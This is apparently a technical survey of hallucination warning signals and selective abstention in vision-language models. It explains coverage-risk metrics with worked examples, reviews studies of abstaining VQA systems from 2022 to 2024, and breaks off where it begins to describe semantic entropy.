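# Early warning of hallucination in vision-language models: perplexity, probes and ensembles compared by coverage and risk

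## How a model can abstain, and how abstaining is scored

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A user can photograph a street sign or a medicine box and ask a question about it. Developers use VLMs in aids for blind people, robots and medical diagnosis tools. The models' answers are nearly always fluent, but some are false. A model may name an object that is not in the picture, or identify an object correctly but get a fact about it wrong. Researchers call such answers hallucinations. A sighted user can compare the answer with the picture, but Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Reliable Visual Question Answering* that users with visual impairments probably have no way to check.

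One response to hallucination is to let the system abstain, or decline to answer. In selective prediction, the system scores how trustworthy each answer is and shows the user "I don't know" in place of any answer with a poor score. This doesn't change the underlying model's accuracy, so its value depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The score can come from the probabilities the model computes while it writes, the vectors inside it, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or a mixture of these.

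### From an image to an answer

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of most current VLMs: a vision encoder, a projection layer and a language model. The vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch contains. The language model cannot use these vectors directly because their format, and often their length, differs from that of its own word vectors. The projection layer converts each one into a vector of the length the language model uses for words. The question becomes a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a vector of that same length. The language model receives the image vectors followed by the question vectors as one sequence.

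*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that model families connect images to text. In the LLaVA family, the vision encoder is frozen, and training fits a linear projection and fine-tunes the language model. In the InstructBLIP family, the vision encoder and language model are both frozen, and training fits only the Q-Former, a module between them.

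Inside the language model the sequence passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position and mixes in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the last word of the question gradually comes to carry information about the picture too. The vector at position $k$ after layer $\ell$ is a hidden state, written $\mathbf{h}_k^{(\ell)}$. After the final layer $L$, a matrix $U$ converts the hidden state at the last position into one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

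$$P(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\left(U\,\mathbf{h}^{(L)}\right)$$

Given a photograph of Stonehenge and the question of which country it stands in, a model might assign a probability of 0.7 to "England", 0.1 to "Scotland" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. The system picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the model produces an end marker. Every token of the finished answer therefore has a probability, and every layer has a hidden state at every position. Most warning signals are computed from either these probabilities or these hidden states.

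A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, and text can be likely for reasons unrelated to the image. *HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and spoken questions from blind people. In these examples, LLaVA-7B gave wrong answers with high confidence to questions that could not be answered from the photograph. The usual explanation is that the model falls back on a language prior, which reflects what people commonly write after such a question.

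### What counts as a hallucination

Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, use "hallucination" to mean output that is factually incorrect or not grounded in the image. Their survey of earlier work lists nonexistent objects, wrong object properties, contradictions of the visual input, and statements that violate visual evidence or common sense. Kogilathota and colleagues add false relations, such as saying a cup is on a table when it is beside it.

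Experiments rarely label answers this finely. Most compare each answer with a reference and count it as a hallucination if it is wrong, so a misread digit, a gap in the model's knowledge and an invented dog all get the same label. The comparison method varies. Miyazato and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each answer against a human-written reference, and Kogilathota and colleagues also used a language model as judge. Ashok and colleagues matched strings, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference or the reference contained it. Under that rule, "not Paris, but Lyon" is correct when the reference is "Paris".

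When Ashok and colleagues asked their models questions that named the object in words, 84.7% of the answers were correct by the containment rule, but only 52.9% of the same answers were correct by exact match. Error rates from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the experiments used the same labelling rule.

Whitehead and colleagues gave partial credit, as is standard for their dataset, in which ten people had answered each question. An answer earns a full point if it matches what four or more of them said, 0.9 if it matches three, 0.6 if it matches two and 0.3 if it matches one. Risk under this scheme is the average shortfall from a full point, so partly correct answers also add to it.

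### Coverage, risk and the threshold

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the study of abstention to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, which looked for the best rule for rejecting an input when all the underlying probabilities are known. El-Yaniv and Wiener themselves set out the two measures that work on VLMs still uses. Let $g(x_i)$ be 1 if the system answers question $x_i$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Over $n$ questions,

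$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i), \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\, g(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)}$$

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Risk is the error rate among those answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener defined both over the population of possible inputs, and researchers estimate them from a test set.

Neither coverage nor risk means much alone, since a system can reach full coverage by answering everything and avoid all errors by answering nothing. *Lost in Contrast* (2026), a study of VLM answering, treats risk as undefined when a system answers nothing, because there are no answers to average over, and reports coverage beside risk for this reason. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that a learner that must guarantee zero errors can face data on which it has to reject practically everything, even when a perfect rule exists. This holds for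 classifiers as simple as a straight line between two classes. They concluded that achieving very small risks may in general require giving up a great deal of coverage.

In practice, the system answers if its confidence score for the answer is at least a threshold $\tau$ and abstains otherwise. Many papers instead use a warning score, where a high value means the answer is suspect, which reverses the inequality. Raising $\tau$ lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

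*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports coverage and risk at several thresholds for 300 questions about videos. With the threshold at zero, the system answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those wrong. At a threshold of 0.71 it answered 63.7% with a risk of 9.4%, and at 0.92 it answered 17.3% with a risk of 1.9%. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 removed only two answers, while raising it from 0.83 to 0.92 removed 137, so the effect of a threshold has to be measured on data. The 1.9% risk at 0.92 comes from a single mistake in 52 answers, and a second mistake would have doubled it.

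Designers usually choose the threshold using a calibration set, a batch of held-back questions with known answers. They pick the setting that answers the most of these questions while keeping risk under the limit. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) follows this procedure for VLMs. The procedure ensures that the limit holds on the calibration set, but it holds only approximately on new questions and may not hold at all if they are of a different kind.

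### Two signals on the same ten answers

Suppose a model has answered ten questions, six of them correctly. Two warning signals, A and B, each rank the ten answers from most to least trustworthy. The wrong answers are at ranks 3, 6, 8 and 10 in A's ranking and at ranks 5, 8, 9 and 10 in B's. Lowering the threshold admits the answers one at a time in rank order, and the risk at each step is the fraction of admitted answers that are wrong.

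| Coverage | Risk with A | Risk with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 33% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% | 14% |
| 80% | 38% | 25% |
| 90% | 33% | 33% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

Curve A stays at zero risk for the first two answers, jumps to a third at the first mistake, falls to 20% after two more right answers, and then climbs unevenly to 40%. Curve B stays at zero until 40% coverage, rises to 20%, falls slightly, and then climbs to 40% over the last three answers. The curves end at the same point because at full coverage the ranking no longer matters and the risk is the model's error rate. They also meet at 50% and 90% coverage. Comparing the signals at 50% coverage alone would show no difference between them, but at 40% coverage A has a risk of 25% and B has a risk of zero.

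The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, condenses the whole curve into one number, with lower values better. For a finite test set, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, compute it as the average of the running error rates:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{(i)}$$

Here $R_{(i)}$ is the risk when the system gives only its $i$ most trusted answers. Averaging the columns of the table gives about 0.25 for A and 0.15 for B. A perfect ranking, with all four errors at the bottom, would still score 0.11 because the model makes those errors at full coverage. A random ranking would average 0.40.

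AURC gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, because an error stays in every later running average. An error at rank 10 affects only the last. Of A's 0.25, the mistake at rank 3 contributes 0.14 and the one at rank 10 contributes 0.01. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weight on confident errors excessive. They propose dividing the number of errors at each step by all $n$ questions instead of by the answered ones, so that an error's weight falls evenly with its rank. On the ten answers this gives 0.17 for A and 0.12 for B, a narrower gap. In their benchmark of 13 confidence scores for classification models, the change altered the order of the methods on five of six datasets. Whether the heavy weight is a flaw depends on the use. Early mistakes matter most in a system that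 must run at very low risk, because it will show only its most trusted answers.

These measures depend only on the order in which the signal ranks the answers. A signal could output 0.02 for every right answer and 0.01 for every wrong one and still give a perfect curve. Luo and colleagues use this to distinguish selective prediction from calibration, the property that answers with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. In the ten-answer example, a signal that assigned 0.6 to every answer would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them.

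### A target, a ranking and a price

AURC includes thresholds that no one would use in its average. A hospital or an app developer is more likely to start from a tolerable error rate and ask how many questions the system can answer within it. Coverage at fixed risk (C@R) measures this. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the longest run of answers, counted from the top of the ranking, whose risk is at most R. At R = 10%, A allows two answers and B four, so C@10% is 20% for A and 40% for B. At R = 20%, coverage rises to 50% for A and 70% for B. A's run of five answers qualifies even though its risk was 33% partway through, because only the risk over the whole run counts.

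To compute C@R, the evaluator picks the best threshold after seeing from the test labels which answers were wrong. Whitehead and colleagues chose this method so that they could compare selectors without also testing how well someone had set the threshold. A C@1% of 30% is therefore an upper limit on the coverage a deployed system would reach at 1% risk, because that system has to fix its threshold beforehand. Dancette and colleagues warn that a threshold set for a given risk does not carry over when the questions change.

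The most widely used measure for detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Signal A orders 17 of these pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.71, and signal B orders 22 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.92.

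Another signal, E, ranks the mistakes 6th, 7th, 9th and 10th. It also orders 22 of the 24 pairs correctly, so it has the same AUROC as B. With a risk limit of 10%, the model can answer five questions with E but only four with B. With a limit of 15%, it can answer seven with B but still only five with E. Which signal is better depends on the risk limit, and AUROC cannot show this because it counts every pair equally, wherever the pair lies in the ranking. Under a strict limit, coverage depends on a few mistakes near the top, which account for only a small part of AUROC.

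AUROC also ignores the model's accuracy and measures only the ranking, as Traub and colleagues note. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.9 whether the model errs on 5% of questions or on half of them, but the risk after abstention will be very different. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) concluded from experiments on text-only models that a strong AUROC does not imply reliable abstention at strict safety thresholds.

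C@R asks the user for a limit on the error rate. The alternative is to ask what a mistake costs. These are two long-standing formulations of the problem, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls them the bounded-improvement model and the cost-based model. Whitehead and colleagues brought the cost-based version to visual question answering under the name effective reliability. In its simplest form, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-c$, an abstention scores 0, and the measure is the average over all questions:

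$$\Phi_c = \frac{(\text{right answers}) - c\,(\text{wrong answers})}{n}$$

On the ten answers with $c = 1$, answering everything scores 0.2. With the best threshold, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.5 with seven questions answered. At $c = 10$, answering everything scores $-3.4$, and the best thresholds allow fewer answers, two with A for a score of 0.2 and four with B for 0.4. No signal could score above 0.6, the model's accuracy. Whitehead and colleagues showed that a system scores its accuracy when it abstains on exactly its wrong answers. Like Dancette and colleagues, they choose the threshold on validation data and then use it to score the test data, so effective reliability penalises a badly placed threshold, whereas C@R does not. With partial credit, the penalty $c$ applies only to answers that none of the ten people gave. An answer that one of them gave earns 0.3 in effective reliability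 but adds 0.7 to the sum of errors in the risk.

The penalty $c$ for a wrong answer also determines how confident a system should be before it answers. If the answer is right with probability $p$, answering scores $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only when $p > c/(1+c)$. This threshold is 50%, about 91% and about 99% for penalties of 1, 10 and 100, the values that Whitehead and colleagues used and that *Lost in Contrast* still uses. Conversely, a required confidence $t$ corresponds to a penalty of $t/(1-t)$.

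Work on text-only models has arrived at the same rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state such confidence targets in their instructions, with 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 as natural choices. It pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, whereas *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses 3, the value the formula gives. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards $1-\tau$ for a right answer and $-\tau$ for a wrong one, which is effective reliability on a different scale. As the paper cautions, a scoring rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right; that estimate has to come from a signal.

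### Perplexity

The most obvious signal is the probability the model gave to its own answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Each extra token multiplies the product by another number below one, so long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that probability is also split among several wordings of a correct answer, so the product can severely understate the model's confidence in any one of them.

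Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging. For an answer of $T$ tokens, where the model gave token $t$ the probability $p_t$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36, the average negative logarithm is 0.34, and the perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 1.41. A perplexity of 1 would mean the model was certain at every step, and higher values mean it was less sure. An answer twice as long, with the same three probabilities repeated, has a product of 0.13 but the same perplexity.

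The literature uses several names for what amounts to one signal. Mushtaq and colleagues use length-normalised confidence (here 0.71), which is one divided by the perplexity. Phillips and colleagues use the mean negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. All three measures rank answers in the same order of confidence, so they produce the same risk-coverage curve.

Averaging can also hide a model's uncertainty about the word that matters most. Consider a ten-token answer in which nine filler tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one word that carries the claim has 0.2. Its perplexity is about 1.19, so it looks safer than the short answer above. Mushtaq and colleagues use the answer "The man is looking up" to illustrate the problem. The claim depends on "up", and a model may give that word a high probability because its confidence tends to grow as the sentence goes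 on, whether or not the image supports it.

### Probes

A probe bypasses the output and works on the hidden states. In its linear form it takes one hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

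Consider a hidden state of only two numbers, (2, −1), and a probe with weights (0.8, 0.5) and $b = -0.4$. The sum is 0.7 and the probe's output is about 0.67, which means the answer is probably wrong. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

To train the probe, the experimenter runs the VLM on questions with known answers, stores the hidden state for each one, and labels each answer right or wrong by the experiment's chosen rule. Ordinary logistic regression then fits $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ so that the output is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. Because the probe learns to predict the label, if the labels come from a judge model or a string match, it learns the quirks of that method along with anything it learns about whether answers are correct. The probe is also specific to the VLM that supplied the hidden states, since another model's hidden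 states are arranged differently.

The choice of hidden state can vary. Ashok and colleagues take a single vector from layer 20. Miyazato and colleagues average the vectors over all the tokens of the answer. Kogilathota and colleagues use a hidden state from before the model has written anything, and they replace the single weighted sum with a small neural network, which can fit more complicated patterns.

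### Two meanings of "ensemble"

Papers in this area use "ensemble" for two different constructions. A score ensemble combines a few finished warning scores of different types. Ashok and colleagues average the predictions of a perplexity method and a probe. A plain average only makes sense if the scores share a scale, but raw perplexity starts at 1 and has no upper limit, while a probe's output stays between 0 and 1. Phillips and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a small logistic regression that takes both scores as input and learns how much weight to give each.

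A detector ensemble combines many detectors of one type, each trained on data from a different part of the model. Miyazato and colleagues train a logistic regression on each layer's hidden states and another on each attention head (one of the parallel units through which a layer draws information from other positions), then keep a few and combine their outputs with another classifier. *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (2025) uses a simpler method, which averages 65 such regressions and replaces the answer with "I don't know" when the result points to a hallucination. A gain from a score ensemble suggests that probabilities and hidden states carry different information, whereas a gain from a detector ensemble is evidence about how the information is spread within the model, not about perplexity.

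### What each signal requires

| Signal | Input from the model | Use of labelled answers | Extra runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | To set the threshold | None |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | To train the probe and set the threshold | None |
| Score ensemble of perplexity and a probe | Token probabilities and hidden states | To train the probe, fit any weights and set the threshold | None |
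| Detector ensemble | Hidden states and attention outputs from many layers | To train, select and combine the detectors and set the threshold | None |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | To set the threshold | Several, plus a comparison of meanings |

Semantic entropy, in the last row, measures how much repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. It takes extra compute because a large model has to answer every question several times.

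For many developers, the choice of method depends on their access to the model before it depends on accuracy. Mushtaq and colleagues distinguish black-box methods, which need no training and can work with a proprietary model, from white-box methods, which need the model's internals and labelled data. Anyone who runs an open model can save its hidden states as it generates an answer, with little extra computation, but customers of a commercial service usually cannot get them. Perplexity falls between the two categories because it needs no internals but requires the service to return token probabilities with the text.

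A probe also needs enough labeled answers to fit thousands of weights, and those answers have to come from the same VLM that the probe will monitor. Perplexity can rank answers without labels, which is a large part of its appeal as a baseline. But even perplexity needs a labeled calibration set to choose the threshold at which the system should abstain to meet a stated risk.

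## The first visual question answering systems trained to abstain, 2022 to 2024

Before 2022, researchers in visual question answering usually scored a model on every question in the test set, and Whitehead and colleagues knew of no model with a built-in way to abstain. Their paper and two that followed in 2023 and 2024 added a way to abstain and measured the result by coverage and risk. Most of the models in the first two papers chose from a fixed list of answers, and the largest had 470 million parameters. Newer models have long since replaced those tested in all three papers, so the coverage figures are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers still use the same measures and run into the same problems.

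### Three ways to decide when to answer

The models of 2022 treated question answering as classification. They computed a raw score for each of a few thousand possible answers, turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and gave the most probable answer. The simplest confidence score, MaxProb, is the probability of that answer and needs no extra training. For a one-token answer it equals one divided by the perplexity, so MaxProb is the forerunner of the perplexity baseline in later work. Like other scores based on answer probabilities, it is too low when the model splits its probability between synonyms such as "sunny" and "clear".

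Calibration, the second method, adjusts the raw scores before the softmax. Whitehead and colleagues used vector scaling, which multiplies the score of each possible answer by a weight and adds a constant. Each answer has its own weight and constant, fitted on held-out questions. If a model scores "yes" too high, vector scaling can lower the score of every "yes", which changes how the system's answers rank by confidence across questions. It occasionally changes the top answer to a question too, so accuracy changes slightly.

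The third method trains a separate small neural network, the selector, to predict how good the answer is. The selector takes four inputs from inside the answering model: a representation of the question, one of the image, one that combines the two, and the raw answer scores. It turns these into a single confidence value. The answering model stays frozen while the selector learns to predict the partial credit that the answer earned from the ten human annotators. In a test with CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models, coverage at 1% risk was 12.9% with partial credit as the training target and 6.5% with right-or-wrong labels.

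All the data came from VQA v2, a standard dataset of questions about everyday photographs. Whitehead and colleagues trained the answering models on its 443,757 training questions. They split the official validation set into 86,138 questions for fitting the calibration and the selector, 21,878 for tuning them and 106,338 for the final test. No image appeared in more than one part.

### Coverage at 1% and 5% risk

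The four answering models were Pythia, ViLBERT, VisualBERT and CLIP-ViL. Pythia had won the field's 2018 competition. ViLBERT and VisualBERT were transformers pretrained on images and text, and CLIP-ViL used the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP.

| Model | Accuracy | MaxProb, 1% risk | Calibration, 1% risk | Selector, 1% risk | MaxProb, 5% risk | Calibration, 5% risk | Selector, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
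| Pythia | 64.6% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 24.0% | 24.4% | 25.9% |
| ViLBERT | 67.5% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 11.3% | 28.6% | 29.4% | 31.1% |
| VisualBERT | 68.4% | 6.9% | 9.7% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 31.7% | 33.1% |
| CLIP-ViL | 70.0% | 6.8% | 12.4% | 15.7% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 37.9% |

With MaxProb, no model could answer more than 7.5% of the questions at 1% risk. The selector raised CLIP-ViL's coverage from about 7,300 test questions to about 16,700. Its advantage shrank at higher risk limits, to under half a percentage point at 20% risk. A selector that ranked CLIP-ViL's answers perfectly would have covered 65.7% of the questions at 1% risk, far more than the best result.

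Wrong labels could distort results at such strict limits, where a few errors determine the coverage. Whitehead and colleagues therefore checked by hand the answers marked wrong at a penalty of 100 per mistake. About 93% really were wrong, and correcting the labels on the rest did not change the ranking of the three methods.

They also trained selectors on one input at a time. A selector that received only the question covered 76% of the validation questions at 20% risk, close to the full version's 82%, but only 0.02% at 1% risk. Some kinds of question are presumably easier than others, and that difference alone is enough to meet a loose limit. A high score at a loose limit is therefore weak evidence that a detector has used the image.

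CLIP-ViL was 2.5 points more accurate than ViLBERT, but with MaxProb its coverage at 1% risk was two-thirds of a point lower. On its own, this is weak evidence that a more accurate model can answer fewer questions at a given risk. The gap is small, ViLBERT's figure comes from a single training run, and CLIP-ViL had much higher coverage at 5% risk and with the other two methods.

Dancette and colleagues later found a clearer case with OFA-Large, a newer model that generates its answer token by token. With more training data, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 77.8%, but its MaxProb coverage at 1% risk fell from 20.6% to 16.3%, averaged over five runs. Coverage at 1% risk depends on a model's most confident mistakes, which can remain even when the model improves on other questions.

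### Labels from peer models

A selector needs examples of the answering model's mistakes, which are scarce in the data that model was trained on. CLIP-ViL got 87% of its training questions right but only about 70% of new ones. Dancette and colleagues trained a selector on the training questions, labelled by how well CLIP-ViL had answered them, and got 6.5% coverage at 1% risk, compared with 5.5% for MaxProb. Whitehead's group had avoided the problem by holding back some questions for the selector, which meant the answering model could not learn from them.

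Learning from Your Peers, the method that Dancette's group proposed, uses all the training data for both the main model and the selector. It divides the training questions into ten parts and trains ten peer models, each on nine of the parts. Each peer then answers the questions in the part left out of its training, and the score for each answer becomes that question's label. A question that a peer gets wrong is probably hard to learn from similar examples. The method then trains the main model on all the questions and trains the selector to predict the labels from the main model's internal features. Only the main model and the selector run when a user asks a question.

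With the peer labels, CLIP-ViL's coverage at 1% risk was 18.4%, compared with 15.8% for the 2022 method. OFA-Large reached 32.9%, which the paper presents as double the previous best. Most of that gain came from changing the answering model, since OFA-Large already reached 30.9% with the 2022 method and the peer labels added about two points.

### Mixing in unfamiliar questions

The paper's more lasting experiment mixed about 5,000 out-of-distribution questions with different numbers of ordinary ones. Dancette and colleagues took the out-of-distribution questions from AdVQA, whose annotators deliberately wrote questions that models trained on VQA v2 get wrong. The photographs come from the same collection as before, so only the questions are unusual. The table gives the results for OFA-Large; its accuracy column is for the model trained on all the data.

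| Share from AdVQA | Accuracy | MaxProb, 1% risk | Selector with held-out labels, 1% risk | Selector with peer labels, 1% risk | MaxProb, 5% risk | Selector with peer labels, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8% | 16.3% | 30.9% | 32.9% | 53.8% | 59.4% |
| 10% | 74.8% | 1.3% | 23.5% | 25.4% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| 33% | 67.8% | 0.1% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 21.0% | 30.9% |
| 50% | 62.9% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 6.2% | 19.7% |
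| 67% | 57.5% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10.3% |

When a tenth of the questions were adversarial, accuracy fell by three points, but MaxProb lost nearly all its coverage at 1% risk. OFA-Large evidently gave some of its wrong answers to the new questions very high probabilities, and at a 1% limit each such mistake has to be offset by 99 correct answers. The selectors kept much more of their coverage. When half or more of the questions came from AdVQA, peer labels lost their advantage, and the selector trained on held-out answers did better at 1% risk.

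Coverage depends on the kind of unfamiliar data as well as the amount. When half the questions came from VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people, the smaller OFA-Base model was 48% accurate, and the peer-label selector covered 11.8% of questions at 1% risk. When half came from AdVQA, accuracy was higher, at 60%, but coverage was only 4.0%. Dancette and colleagues attribute this to VizWiz being easier to tell apart from the training data, since both its images and its questions differ, while AdVQA asks trick questions about ordinary photographs. They also tried giving the selector scores from out-of-distribution detectors and training it on other unusual datasets, but neither changed coverage at 1% risk by as much as one percentage point.

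All these figures use the best threshold for each test mixture. Thresholds set beforehand on validation data worked well for ordinary VQA v2 questions. With OFA-Large and peer labels, a threshold set for 5% risk gave 4.99% risk on the test set. On the mixture with a tenth of its questions from AdVQA, the same threshold gave 6.3%, and one set for 10% gave 12.0%. MaxProb exceeded its risk targets by almost the same amount. The trained selector ranked answers better than MaxProb, but its thresholds were no more dependable.

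On effective reliability with a penalty of 100 per wrong answer, OFA-Large with peer labels scored 0.19 on ordinary questions, 0.10 when a tenth of the questions came from AdVQA, and −0.13 when a third did. A system that never answers scores zero, so users would have been better off with no answers on the last mixture. CLIP-ViL, though less accurate, still scored 0.03 on that mixture.

### Looking again before abstaining

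By 2024 the main worry had become systems that abstain too much. When Srinivasan and colleagues allowed BLIP2, a general-purpose VLM, a 10% error rate on A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that need outside knowledge or common sense, it answered fewer than 4% of the questions. It withheld 94% of its correct answers. Their remedy, ReCoVERR, leaves confident answers alone and investigates the doubtful ones:

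1. The VLM answers the question. If its confidence reaches the threshold, the system gives the answer.
2. Otherwise a language model rewrites the question and answer as a statement to be checked, such as "The floor tiles have two colours."
3. An object detector and a captioning model supply some first facts about the image.
4. GPT-3.5 writes ten follow-up questions, and the VLM answers them from the image.
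5. The system keeps a follow-up answer as reliable if the VLM's confidence in it is at least one minus the permitted risk, so at least 90% for a 10% limit.
6. A reliable answer also has to be relevant. A language model estimates how likely the original statement is if the new fact is true and if it is false, and the two estimates must differ by at least 0.2.
7. If the collected facts make the statement at least 90% likely, the system gives the original answer. If not, it asks more questions, and after ten rounds it abstains.

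In one example, the VLM answered with a confidence of 0.53 that the colours of a bus matched the British flag. When asked directly about the colours, it answered with a confidence of 0.93 that the bus was yellow and blue. ReCoVERR used the second answer to reject the first.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested three VLMs on 1,075 A-OKVQA questions and used GPT-3.5 to judge each answer against ten human answers. After recalibrating InstructBLIP's confidence scores, they compared ReCoVERR with plain abstention and with a version of ReCoVERR that stops after the detector and captions. Each cell below gives coverage, then measured risk.

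| Model | Permitted risk | Plain abstention | Detector and captions only | ReCoVERR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 10% | 3.8%, 6.1% | 23.5%, 13.8% | 26.0%, 14.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 26.4%, 8.5% | 34.1%, 10.4% | 38.7%, 11.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 25.1%, 8.2% | 30.0%, 9.6% | 45.4%, 11.3% |
| BLIP2 | 20% | 24.1%, 14.9% | 35.1%, 17.0% | 47.3%, 21.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 20% | 56.6%, 17.5% | 59.7%, 17.8% | 65.0%, 18.6% |
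| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 59.3%, 16.5% | 61.8%, 17.3% | 72.7%, 19.5% |

ReCoVERR raised coverage by 8 to 23 percentage points but exceeded the 10% risk limit with every model. At that limit, nearly all of BLIP2's gain came from the detector and captions, while most of LLaVA-1.5's came from the follow-up questions.

The table's rows compare systems running at different risks, so they don't show how much coverage improves at a fixed risk. Plain abstention made fewer errors than its limit allowed. For LLaVA-1.5 at the 20% limit, ReCoVERR added 13.4 points of coverage and 4.4 points of errors, so about a third of the added answers were wrong, although the design aimed for at most a fifth. The total error rate stayed under 20% only because the original answers were more accurate than required.

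The method relies on the VLM's confidence in its follow-up answers being accurate. Lowering the minimum confidence for accepting these answers from 0.8 to 0.5 raised the risk for a recalibrated BLIP2 from 16.1% to 28.4%, against a limit of 20%. The method also exceeded this limit on a new dataset. With settings tuned on A-OKVQA, the recalibrated BLIP2 reached a risk of 25.7% on the similar OK-VQA, while plain abstention stayed at 15.4%.

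### What later work took over

Coverage at fixed risk is now used beyond questions about photographs. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) reports coverage for questions about video with sound at the same four risk levels as in 2022: 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) applies the same option to answer or abstain to captions and class labels.

The selector is the precursor of the probes in later hallucination work. Both are small networks that learn from a frozen model's internal vectors whether its answer is right. Mushtaq and colleagues class the selector with the hidden-state methods and re-test it on newer VLMs under the name MSF. Whitehead and colleagues had also tried a one-layer linear version. With CLIP-ViL at 1% risk, it covered 10.4% of questions, compared with 12.9% for the two-layer network and 13.3% for a small transformer. They concluded that the choice of inputs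 and training target mattered more than the network's design.

Marcus Rohrbach, a co-author of the 2022 and 2023 papers, has since criticised this line of work. In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) object that a selector built on internal features works with only one model and cannot be used with commercial models that hide those features, and that ReCoVERR needs far more computation to abstain than to answer. Their own selector uses only the answering model's output, including the parts of the image it zoomed in on. They trained it on one small open model and applied it unchanged to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro. Gemini-3-Pro got 81% of AdVQA right, but with the selector it could answer only 33% of the questions at 10% risk. On VizWiz it could answer 8% at 20% risk.

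Thresholds were still a problem, this time because they were too strict. Rodriguez and Rohrbach set a threshold on one dataset, with a penalty of 2 per wrong answer, and used it for o3 on five others. On HR-Bench-8k, a set of questions about very large images, the effective reliability was 0.18. o3 got 82% of those questions right, so it would have scored 0.46 by answering all of them.

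## Asking again: warnings from repeated and rephrased answers

Customers of closed models such as o3 and Gemini-3-Pro cannot read the hidden states that a probe needs. They can sometimes get token probabilities, depending on the model and its settings. In early 2026, users discussed access to these probabilities for the GPT-5 series on OpenAI's developer forum. According to an error message quoted by one user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, OpenAI did not support token probabilities for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. A reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces this restriction back to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The user who started *GPT-5.1/5.2* got probabilities from both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list when the request also required a fixed answer format.

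These reports concern one company and predate GPT-6.2 Astra, so a developer who wants to use perplexity has to test the exact model and settings. Text is the only output that every service returns. A customer can always ask again, and if two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known way to turn repeated answers into a score is semantic entropy. Zhang and Carlone (2026), in *FUSE*, credit it to a 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar on text-only models. The calculation has three steps:

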